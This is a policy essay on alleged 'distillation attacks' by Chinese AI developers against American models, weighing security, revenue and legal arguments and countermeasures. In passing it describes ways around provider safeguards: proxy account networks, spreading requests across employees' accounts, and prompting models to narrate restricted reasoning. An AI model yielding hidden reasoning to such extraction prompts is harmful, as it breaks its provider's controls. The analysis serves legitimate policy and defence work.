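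This argument does not require proof that the Chinese government ordered the distillation, because an army can download an open-weight model like anyone else. Just Security's author also uses it to answer the many critics who call American companies hypocritical for complaining about distillation after training their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. The author replies that writers can sue those companies in American courts, and that the US government would have an interest in what reaches the Chinese military even if the companies had behaved just as badly as the distillers.

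The reply is sound, but the argument behind it applies to much more than distillation. China's armed forces would gain just as much from an equally good model that a Chinese company built on its own. Distillation differs because an American company is supplying the help and can try to cut it off. That justifies trying to block the accounts used for it even if the military gain is modest, but sanctions that could provoke retaliation need better evidence that the gain is large.

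### Revenue that pays for research

The argument about revenue begins as a business complaint and becomes a security claim only in its last two steps:

1. American companies spend billions of dollars developing frontier models and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees.
2. Distillers obtain some of the same abilities for much less, then sell them cheaply or give them away.
3. American companies lose customers or have to cut their prices.
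4. *The lost revenue is large enough to slow American frontier research.*
5. The United States relies on that research for its security, so slower research makes it less secure.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs until a cheap rival matches it. With a 12-month lead, the developer earns $6 billion and has $2 billion left to put into its next model, but with a six-month lead it earns $3 billion and loses $1 billion. Investors who expect the shorter lead may not fund the model at all, in which case the developer is harmed before it loses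 any customers.

The Bloomberg report on OpenAI's letter moves from commercial harm to national security harm in two sentences. The first is that free Chinese models could threaten the business of companies that charge for theirs, a complaint any company with a cheaper competitor could make. The second is that this imbalance "risks eroding the US advantage over China". Neither sentence explains why a loss to OpenAI's shareholders would weaken the country's defences.

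The best defence of the step from lost revenue to weaker national security is that the American government does not build frontier models itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed that governments and firms closely tied to them used to develop technologies of this strategic importance, whereas private industry now develops frontier AI. She was arguing for more disclosure to the government, but her observation also supports the argument about revenue. If customers' fees now pay for research that a defence budget would once have funded, a sharp fall in those fees resembles a cut in defence research. Similarly, a government that buys its submarines from one private shipyard has a security interest in keeping the yard solvent, even though its owners benefit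 too.

That makes the step legitimate in principle but hard to establish. A company can lose a lot of money without its research slowing enough to affect national security. A Chinese developer that matched an American model through its own research would take the same customers, and few people would call that an attack. If the concern is money for research, the government could pay for the research directly, without having to prove what any distiller gained. Even the commercial danger is disputed within OpenAI. According to Semafor, co-founder Greg Brockman disagreed with the idea that cheap Chinese models would undercut the company on price.

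Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique, interprets the argument as an attempt by American companies to protect their investment returns with the government's help. That is a fair description of their motive, but the shipyard's owners would have the same one. The Just Security article includes lost revenue among the reasons for action but does not rest its case on it, which seems right.

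### Acting before the size of the effect is known

All four arguments depend on how much distillation adds, and their supporters acknowledge that they do not know. Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". In *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a follow-up article in Just Security, the same Law Reform Institute author concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any Chinese company's development. IAPS notes that a teacher model's answers do not always improve the student model, but argues that, "regardless of their current efficacy", distillation campaigns could do enough harm to justify a "precautionary response".

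There are two good reasons for acting early. The first is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent any harm. The second is that proof may never arrive. CNAS explains that measuring the effect of distillation directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

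CNAS infers the benefit from the companies' behaviour rather than measuring it. It argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market have put sustained effort into distillation, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. This is reasonable evidence that they gain something, but weaker evidence that they gain a lot. IAPS describes the expected cost of distillation to these companies as trivial, so even a small gain could be reason enough to continue.

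The precautionary argument can be written as a simple test. A measure is worth taking when

$$p \times r \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that distillation does serious harm, $H$ is the size of that harm, $r$ is the share of it that the measure would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of the measure. Suppose the harm is 100 and the cost is 5. If the measure prevents half of the harm, it is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 10%. If it prevents only a twentieth, it would barely break even if the harm were certain.

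Those who favour early action tend to stress the possible harm from distillation, while Toner focuses on the drawbacks of countermeasures and how much they would prevent. She accepts the strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but considers it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Stricter controls on accounts would also block some legitimate customers and could make American companies less competitive. A narrow focus on distillation could draw attention away from the theft of model weights, which would give a rival far more. Sanctions could do more harm still, and the Just Security article acknowledges that Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, including the rare earths that American industry depends on.

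The objection limits what precaution can justify, but does not defeat the case for it. Sharing the signs of fraudulent accounts among American companies is easy to do, easy to reverse and useful against other kinds of misuse, so it needs little proof about distillation. Imposing blocking sanctions on a major Chinese company needs much more. Toner recommends measures of the easier, reversible kind, while the Just Security article proposes escalating in stages and setting out the evidence and the conditions for lifting penalties along the way. Huizenga's bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and assess the economic and security consequences. The Just Security article predicts that this process will produce findings on how much each company's models owe to distillation, and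 treats those findings as particularly important.

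## The argument that distillation is ordinary competition

Many people who build or invest in AI models regard distillation as a normal way for developers to learn from each other, not as a security issue. They see the American complaint as one from market leaders facing cheaper rivals.

Nathan Lambert has made this case most fully. He has helped build the open Olmo models at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He worries that the phrase "distillation attack" will cast suspicion on a technique that smaller developers use throughout post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained model into a useful assistant. He believes most startups and smaller research groups have "very likely" distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He doesn't defend everything Chinese developers allegedly did, and thinks stopping them from hacking or jailbreaking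 APIs matters for America's lead.

Bill Gurley, an investor at the venture capital firm Benchmark, called free, open models "proper competition that should be welcomed" in a Washington Post op-ed published days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable*. Companies have built large businesses on free software for three decades, and he sees nothing sinister in Chinese developers doing the same. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) quotes his claim that nearly everyone in the AI economy has reason to prefer open models except Anthropic and OpenAI, whose profits they threaten. His argument is a good defence of releasing models openly, but it doesn't settle whether a developer trained a particular model fairly, since a company can also undercut its rivals with a product it built improperly.

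### American developers do it too

The best-known admission came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill one another. When the lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he answered, "Partly." He later told the court that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to TechRound, citing Reuters.

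Musk's admission is good evidence about xAI, because he was under cross-examination and gained nothing by making it. It is weaker evidence about the industry, since he had an obvious reason to present his own company's conduct as normal. Validating a model can also mean checking its answers without any training. Musk did not make clear how much xAI took or how it got access. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI lists Grok among the American models that Chinese developers distilled, so xAI appears in this dispute both as a company that used distillation and as one whose model was distilled.

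Nvidia has published far more detail. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 550 billion parameters, names the teacher models for many skills. Two DeepSeek models wrote the answers for 3.7 million mathematics examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced about 370,000 conversations by working through command-line tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder demonstrated how to fix faults in real software, and Z.AI's GLM-5 supplied chat responses. Models from four of the six companies in the advisory thus helped to train a leading American open model. Much of the programming material came from an American model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

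Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did something similar, possibly on a smaller scale. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the company did the initial training of its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

| Developer | Student | Teachers | Access to the teachers |
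|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen, GLM and gpt-oss models | Open-weight models |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight model |
| Ai2 | Olmo | A mix of open and closed models | Partly in what Lambert calls a grey area of providers' terms |
| xAI | Its own models | OpenAI's models, "partly" | Not disclosed |

If the American accusations are right, some of these models got abilities indirectly from Claude and GPT. According to Sequoia, Chinese developers extract abilities from closed American models without permission and publish the results, which American developers then lawfully train on. The terms for GPT and Claude prohibit American developers from doing this directly.

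### Beijing's defence

The Chinese government made the same argument privately to US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu, and publicly after the September advisory. The Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique for "mutual learning among AI models", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the state-media report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the Beijing researcher Liu Wei accused Washington of habitually confusing commercial competition with national security.

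Nvidia's report supports the ministry's claim that American firms distill Chinese models, but it is weak evidence of a double standard because the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use. The comparison with xAI is harder for Washington to answer. OpenAI's terms forbid both American and Chinese rivals from training on its outputs, yet officials have directed their threats of sanctions at Chinese companies. They can justify the difference only by what the owner of a distilled model might do with it, so the dispute is again about military use and lost safeguards.

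Beijing's position barely answers the specific accusations. On the day the ministry praised mutual learning, reports emerged that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that Mao did not address the allegations against individual companies or the agencies' account of how requests reached American models. Calling the technique neutral also does little to help Beijing's case, because Kratsios himself has called its legitimate use vital.

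### Learning from a rival's product

Studying a competitor's product is normal in most industries. Carmakers buy each other's cars and take them apart, and this isn't generally considered an attack. A distiller likewise pays for the teacher model's answers and learns from them, and the model keeps working as before.

The usual reply is that the accused Chinese companies differ from ordinary developers in scale and deception. Ryan Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, emphasises deception. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he accepts that every AI lab distills, and wants Washington to punish "industrial-scale fraud" rather than distillation itself.

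Scale is a poor way to distinguish between cases of distillation. Nvidia's 3.7 million mathematics examples from DeepSeek's models slightly outnumber the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. An example and an exchange are not quite the same unit, and Anthropic's later figure for Alibaba is far larger, but counts alone can't separate Nvidia's case from Moonshot's.

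Whether the developer gave permission distinguishes them much better. Nvidia used models whose developers had released the weights, and such releases come with conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset, notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on that data must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Nvidia also took a public collection of more than 97,000 research sessions performed by gpt-oss-120b and removed those with sources not cleared for commercial use, which left about 21,700. The companies that Anthropic accuses had no permission, and allegedly lied about who they were to reach a product that Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

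The comparison with dismantling a competitor's car fails because a carmaker owns the car it takes apart, whereas an API customer has agreed to conditions. Deceiving Anthropic wrongs the company, but it isn't evidence that the country is in danger, because a company that lied to obtain useless answers would have committed the same fraud.

### The accusers' own training data

Critics call American companies hypocrites for training their own models on other people's writing without permission, and this charge matters for policy as well as fairness. Sokhansanj argues that AI abilities and economic power will become more concentrated if frontier developers may learn from everyone while the law stops everyone else from learning from their models. He therefore opposes any new property right in model outputs. Sequoia adds that leading AI models would not exist without training on the open web.

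The companies' best answer is that a public web page differs from a product sold under terms. Someone who posts an essay online invites the world to read it, while Anthropic sells its models' output to customers who have agreed not to use it to build a competitor. The student model is also a direct substitute for its teacher, whereas a language model is a poor substitute for any single essay.

That answer fits the open web better than it fits what the companies have done. Books are also sold as products, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies it had downloaded. Reddit sued the company the same year, alleging that it had scraped users' posts in breach of the site's terms. AI companies have also argued in copyright cases that training extracts patterns from a text without taking the text itself, and a distiller could make almost the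 same argument about its use of Claude's answers.

The companies could resolve this inconsistency by respecting writers' terms as strictly as they want customers to respect their own, though that would be expensive. Until they do, they are in a weak position to ask for new property rights or to call distillation theft.

### Who would pay for broad restrictions

The practical objection is that U.S. action against Chinese developers could hurt American companies that use their models. Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026, according to figures Sequoia cites. Nearly 200 American startups wrote to the Trump administration in July opposing a ban on Chinese open-weight models. "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die," the founder Suhail Doshi said in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups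 are fighting back*, adding that the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic.

Large companies joined in, with Nvidia and Microsoft leading a letter that urged policymakers to promote open-weight models. Fortune (2026) listed Meta and Palantir among the signatories. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the text of that letter, compares open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Startups and large companies both gain from cheap models, so their predictions deserve the same caution as Anthropic's.

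Academics have less money at stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can modify an open model and study its workings in ways they can't with a closed one. Lambert estimates that building a replacement with a real community of users would take more than six months, and that by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects.

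He fears vague rules that would make open models risky to use, though he doesn't expect Congress to ban the models outright. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whether its developer trained it on Claude's answers, so if using a distilled model created legal liability, a cautious American company would avoid every Chinese model, even those made without distillation. The problem could extend to American models. A rule that treated distilled abilities as stolen goods would have to specify whether Nemotron, which learned from DeepSeek, was also stolen.

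Rules aimed at fraud instead of the technique would avoid most of this. The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. The startups' association asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Fedasiuk thinks a general ban would artificially protect two or three frontier developers and would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data. American Action Forum's *AI Distillation* also recommends restricting the unauthorised taking of proprietary abilities, not the technique itself.

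The feared ban has not happened so far. A White House official dismissed reports of one as "baseless speculation", and Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Even a narrow penalty could hurt American users. If sanctions led Moonshot to stop publishing its models, Americans could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

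### Whether dependence keeps Chinese developers behind

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, gives a different reason for restraint. After visiting most of China's leading AI developers, he concluded that some of them distill because they lack good training data. American developers can buy expert-written examples from specialist companies such as Scale and Surge. China has no comparable industry, and one team that tried local suppliers told his group that the quality was poor. Distillation fills the gap cheaply, but a developer that relies on it never learns to manage without it. Xu suggests that letting some distillation continue "may not be a bad idea" if Washington wants to keep China behind. A complete cut-off would set Chinese companies back temporarily, but they would then build the data industry they need.

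Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in their own distillation paper that relying too heavily on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reported.

Xu rests his case partly on the claim that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. This is too strong, because a developer can combine several teachers or add reinforcement learning, in which the student improves through its own attempts. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on coding tests, so if Moonshot did distill Fable, as Kratsios alleges, the student overtook its teacher on those tests. Xu also expected the large technology groups to need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses. He observed that Anthropic had not caught any of them distilling, but Anthropic accused Alibaba of it the same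 month.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation contributes little. Distillation can hold Chinese developers back only if they rely on it heavily, and in that case it is helping them considerably now. Someone worried about cyberattacks in the next year or two will not be much reassured that China will be in a weaker position in ten years.

A partial test began in autumn 2026, as American companies tightened their defences against distillation. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new American limits on overseas computing power threatened to push the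 release into 2027. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

A delay of weeks fits Xu's prediction of a temporary setback, and the new design may be an early sign of the self-sufficiency he expects a cut-off to produce. But only one anonymous source links the delay to the safeguards, and the performance claim comes from Z.AI itself. A shortage of chips would also push a developer towards smaller models, whether or not it could still distill Claude.

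## The argument that the wrong is fraudulent access, and what the law says

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, wants the US government to sanction Chinese developers that used networks of fake accounts to copy American models. He would not sanction those that trained on the open internet or on models whose makers chose to release them openly. Sokhansanj also wants the government to pursue those who use false identities or evade blocks, and opposes treating a model's answers as property. On this view, the wrong is how a developer got the answers, not training on them.

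The argument appeals partly because investigators can look for fraudulent access in account records and payments, without examining how anyone trained a model or working out how much the student model gained. But Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj disagree about what existing law forbids. Fedasiuk calls the conduct theft of trade secrets, while Sokhansanj thinks a court would very probably reject that claim.

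An invented case helps to test them. A Chinese developer called Lantern opens an account in its own name with an American provider that accepts Chinese customers. It agrees to terms that forbid training a competing model, pays the list price for 100,000 answers to programming questions, and trains a model on them. The provider notices, closes the account and tells Lantern in writing not to come back. A month later Lantern returns through 200 accounts in invented names, hides its internet address behind a proxy service, and collects another million answers, which it uses exactly as it used the first batch.

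| Claim | What the accuser must prove | Open account | Return under false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Lantern copied expression that a person wrote and the provider owns | Very weak | Very weak |
| Patent | Lantern used every element of a valid patent claim | Depends on the patent | Depends on the patent |
| Trade secret | Lantern took a protected secret by improper means | Very weak | Arguable |
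| Contract | Lantern broke an agreement and caused a loss | Clear breach, uncertain loss | Probable breach, uncertain loss |
| Computer fraud | Lantern intentionally entered a computer without permission and obtained information | Very weak | Fairly strong |

### Copyright and patents

American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answer to a programming question generally has no copyright for Lantern to infringe, and a false name doesn't change that. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* (Hulse, Newby and colleagues), lawyers at the firm Fenwick also doubt that the student model is itself an illegal copy of its teacher. The student may have a different architecture, and copyright protects expression, whereas a model is mostly a very large set of numbers.

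AI companies have their own reason to avoid this claim. If a company argued that protected material passes through a model into its answers, it would help the authors who are suing it over its training data.

Lawyers disagree more about patents. Sokhansanj calls them a poor fit because distilling a model doesn't by itself copy a patented invention, and notes that the leading developers haven't alleged infringement. Hulse and colleagues think a patent could work if the provider planned for it. The provider would patent the process of running a new kind of teacher model, generating answers from it, and training a student model on those answers. It could also try to claim the resulting student as a product of that process. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which about four in five infringement verdicts between competitors led to a permanent injunction, a court order to stop infringing.

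That remedy would be powerful but hard to obtain. Distillation has been public knowledge since 2015, so the patent would need to rest on something new in the teacher, which the provider would have to disclose in the application. The provider would then have to prove that Lantern's student came from that teacher, and Hulse and colleagues concede that this may depend on better watermarks. American patents also have limited reach over training done in China.

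### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. The Act lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret, but expressly permits reverse engineering. Lantern therefore looks safe for what it did through the account it opened honestly, but not for what it did under false names. The provider sells answers to anyone with an account, so it still has to identify what secret Lantern took.

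The best precedent for the provider is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life insurers' prices and let anyone look up individual quotes online. According to Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* (2020), its competitors allegedly posed as licensees to get into the database, and they used software to collect quotes in bulk. The trial court put the number collected at between 3 million and 43.5 million, according to the law firm FisherBroyles (2024).

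The federal appeals court in Atlanta nevertheless found that the database as a whole could be a secret. Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation* (2020) explains that looking up quotes by hand would generally be fine, but taking a large part of the database by machine could be improper. The court compared the scraping to secret aerial photography in an older case, where the target was also open to view. Sokhansanj understates the precedent by mentioning only that the court allowed the claim to proceed. In August 2024, the same court upheld the finding that the competitors were liable.

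Fedasiuk similarly argues that the secret in an AI model is its underlying behaviour, which is spread across millions of conversations and which a rival can extract only by collecting them systematically. He concedes that a single answer from Claude or ChatGPT isn't the secret. On this reading, one answer is like one insurance quote, and the model's underlying behaviour is like the database.

The comparison with Compulife fails in an important respect. Compulife's database existed before anyone queried it, and the competitors ended up with a usable part of it. A language model generates its answers on request, and the distiller uses them to build a different model. A court would also ask the provider to identify the trade secret, and "our model is good at fixing software" describes a product's quality, which rivals are normally free to match.

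A provider would have a stronger claim if it focused on something it actually hides, such as full reasoning traces. Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining these would change the case, but in July he found no evidence that distillers had done so. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, however, alleges that reasoning was extracted. According to SecureWorld, DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their thinking step by step despite the providers' restrictions. The provider would have an identifiable secret if the narration closely matched the hidden trace, but not if the model just made up a new explanation.

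In his article, Fedasiuk argues that providers protect their models with passwords, payment and usage limits, but he also describes their interfaces as "embarrassingly porous". A distiller's lawyer would quote that description to dispute that the provider took reasonable steps.

Even a provider with a valid trade secret would have to connect it to the finished product. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, expects an "uphill legal battle" to prove that the answers taken produced the resulting abilities. Compulife could show that its revenue fell and that quotes from its software kept appearing on the competitors' website, but evidence that clear is rare with a student model.

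Calling distillation trade secret theft could also lead to penalties outside court. IAPS wants the government to consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law on trade secret theft, against the accused companies. Sokhansanj fears that if officials define distillation itself as trade secret theft, the definition will spread to lawsuits between private companies. American startups that distilled a model through accounts in their own names could then face the same accusation.

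### Breach of contract

Lantern broke its contract as soon as it trained a competing model, and the provider wouldn't need to prove deception. But Lantern paid the list price for every answer, so the provider lost money only if customers later chose Lantern's model over its own. Suppose that model takes $10 million of the provider's sales, but would have taken $9 million without the distilled answers. The breach then cost the provider $1 million in sales, and less in profit. To prove that loss, the provider would have to show how capable Lantern's model would have been without the answers. The security argument depends on the same counterfactual uplift.

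Hulse and colleagues think a breach is likely but leave open whether a court would award lost profits or order Lantern to stop using the student model. They also consider trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, which eBay used in 2000 against a company whose software was crawling its auction listings. That claim typically requires some harm to the computer system, and a customer who sends prompts and pays for them causes little harm of that kind.

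Returning under false names makes Lantern's deception worse but can make the contract harder to enforce. If Lantern accepted the terms under an invented name, it is probably still bound by them. If it bought access from a proxy service, the service may be the only party that agreed to the terms, and the provider might have to sue the service for breach or Lantern for inducing it.

Collecting the money is another problem. Fedasiuk says an American court could make Anthropic answer to authors, while Moonshot won't pay in any forum. That is a little too sweeping, since American courts do give judgments against foreign companies. How much the winner can collect depends on where the loser keeps its assets, so a lawsuit threatens a large group with business in the United States, such as Alibaba, more than a startup in Beijing.

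### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and Lantern plainly obtained information, so the argument would be about whether Lantern had permission.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to search a database for an improper purpose. He used the computer in his patrol car, according to Epstein Becker Green's *U.S. Supreme Court favors narrower reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because he was entitled to enter the part of the system he searched, whatever his reasons. It compared permission to a gate that is either up, letting the user in, or down. Lantern had permission to use its first account, and its plan to train a rival model didn't change that.

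Using a false name isn't enough to make access a crime either, at least under the reasoning of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sandvig v. Sessions*. Academics wanted to test job websites for race and sex discrimination by submitting false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. The court concluded that merely violating a website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. A broader reading would have exposed people doing useful research to prosecution.

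The written ban changes Lantern's legal position. *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (Ambro, 2025) concerned a woman who had stopped working for a charity but could still open a board member's email. She read the messages and passed documents to a friend, Eddings, who threatened to release them unless the charity paid. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia overturned Eddings's conviction because the charity had taken no step to withdraw the other woman's access before she used it, and her resignation alone didn't count as withdrawal. The opinion also discusses former employees who borrowed a colleague's password after their company had cancelled their own, and whose convictions stood. After the ban, Lantern's position is much closer to theirs.

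Its methods resemble those in *USA v. Cuomo* (Kearse, 2025). Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff started false applications for unemployment benefit in the debtors' names, using their social security numbers, until a state's computer displayed their employer. When states blocked the firm's internet address, the staff disguised it. Cuomo argued that anyone could open an account on New York's website. The appeals court in New York upheld his convictions, because users had to prove their identity in a second check before they could see the employment records.

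Lantern would try to distinguish itself from Cuomo on two grounds. First, Cuomo impersonated real people to see records meant only for them, whereas Lantern got answers that the provider sells to the public. Second, New York required only a name and a working email address to open an account, and that check didn't decide the case. A provider that lets in anyone with an email address and a payment card has a weaker gate than one that verifies its customers. The Supreme Court has also left open whether a ban that exists only in a contract counts as a closed gate. A provider has a stronger case if it has closed an account and blocked an address than if it relies only on a clause in its terms.

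For the real companies, the evidence of evasion is reasonably good. Wildeford and Bearman describe proxy networks in which a new account replaces each one that a provider bans, and the NSA, CISA and FBI report systems that automatically switch routes when a provider tries to block them. Maldonado thinks violations of the Act are "likely present". But the Act punishes intentional conduct. If a provider bans an account held at a reseller under a false identity, a prosecutor has to show that the developer knew it no longer had permission to use the service. Providers could make this easier to prove by writing to each company they suspect and barring it by name from their services.

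Fedasiuk would add wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over a communications network. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a fraudster can be guilty without intending to cause the victim financial loss, so Lantern could be guilty even if it paid full price for the answers. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that the answers, or access to the model, count as property.

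Maldonado points out that neither law is easy to enforce against people in China. A criminal case could be more effective against resellers and account suppliers in countries that cooperate with American investigators.

### Finding the accounts

If the wrong is fraudulent access, the most direct remedy is to detect it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts that send as much traffic as a large company. Distillers try to keep each account's use low enough to avoid notice. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe StepFun balancing its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. A provider therefore has to look for links between accounts, as Anthropic did.

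Fedasiuk argues that this work is primarily the AI companies' responsibility. He writes that if a company wants the government to treat its answers as strategic assets, it should secure them accordingly.

Better detection won't catch developers that train on logs of other people's conversations with a model. Lawfare describes such logs as a by-product of China's AI industry. A rule aimed only at fraudulent access would do little to restrain a developer that never evaded a block itself.

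### Sharing information between rivals

A distiller can spread its requests across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. The providers would detect more distillation if they shared information, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement among three leading AI companies on which customers to refuse could look like a boycott.

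According to Just Security, courts would probably allow AI companies to exchange narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. But companies would need legal advice on each exchange, and cautious lawyers would slow the process. Companies share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg reported in April that this sharing remained limited because members were unsure what the rules allowed.

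Other industries have faced this problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share such information with each other and with the government (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). The Act includes an antitrust exemption.

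Whether that exemption covers distillation is uncertain. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service. Lantern's 200 false accounts would fit the definition better than its original breach, and Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj would draw the line in roughly the same place. The Just Security article proposes that Congress add an explicit exemption for AI security, and its author's organisation has asked the two agencies for guidance on distillation. Huizenga's bill on model theft would set up a channel between companies and the government, but it doesn't address sharing among companies.

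The existing exemption could also lapse. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress renewed it only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill that would extend the law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

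A lapse might do less harm than its opponents fear. When the law expired in autumn 2025, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, saw almost no change in the rate of sharing among its members. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* quotes him saying that the real damage was to their willingness to share with the federal government. But those organisations had been sharing for years, whereas AI companies are still getting used to it and their lawyers have less experience to reassure them.

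Sharing can also harm legitimate customers. If one provider wrongly identifies a startup as a front for a distiller and passes its details to the others, the startup could lose access to every leading model at once. A workable system would need a way to correct mistakes that have already been shared.

### Altering answers in secret

The most contentious advice in the September advisory is to give suspected distillers subtly different answers. A provider might reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, have it reach the right result another way, or vary its style. According to SecureWorld, the agencies recommend doing this without telling the customer, because a distiller that knew would switch to another account. They would make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators and tell them about any change.

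It is less clear how sure a provider should be that an account is distilling before acting. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer in their summary to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests. The difference matters because distillers are rare among heavy users. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million heavily used accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. For only a tenth of the flagged accounts to be innocent, the provider would have to cut the share of innocent accounts it flags from 1% to about 0.01%.

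A customer who is given worse answers by mistake may blame the model, or not notice until a fault turns up in the finished software, whereas one who loses an account by mistake knows to complain. A university team that sends thousands of similar questions to measure a model's ability could publish results for a version that nobody else uses. The exception for researchers helps only if the provider knows who they are, and some evaluators prefer to test anonymously so that the provider can't prepare for them. A provider that charges full price for a named model and quietly delivers less might itself face a complaint about deception, unless its terms clearly allow this.

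An alteration that gives a correct answer by a different route does an innocent customer little harm, but one that makes the reasoning shallower can lead to a wrong answer. Providers could use the first kind when they are unsure whether a customer is distilling, and close the account when they are confident. The alterations may not stay secret, since the agencies themselves report that distillers check the quality of what they receive to spot such defences.

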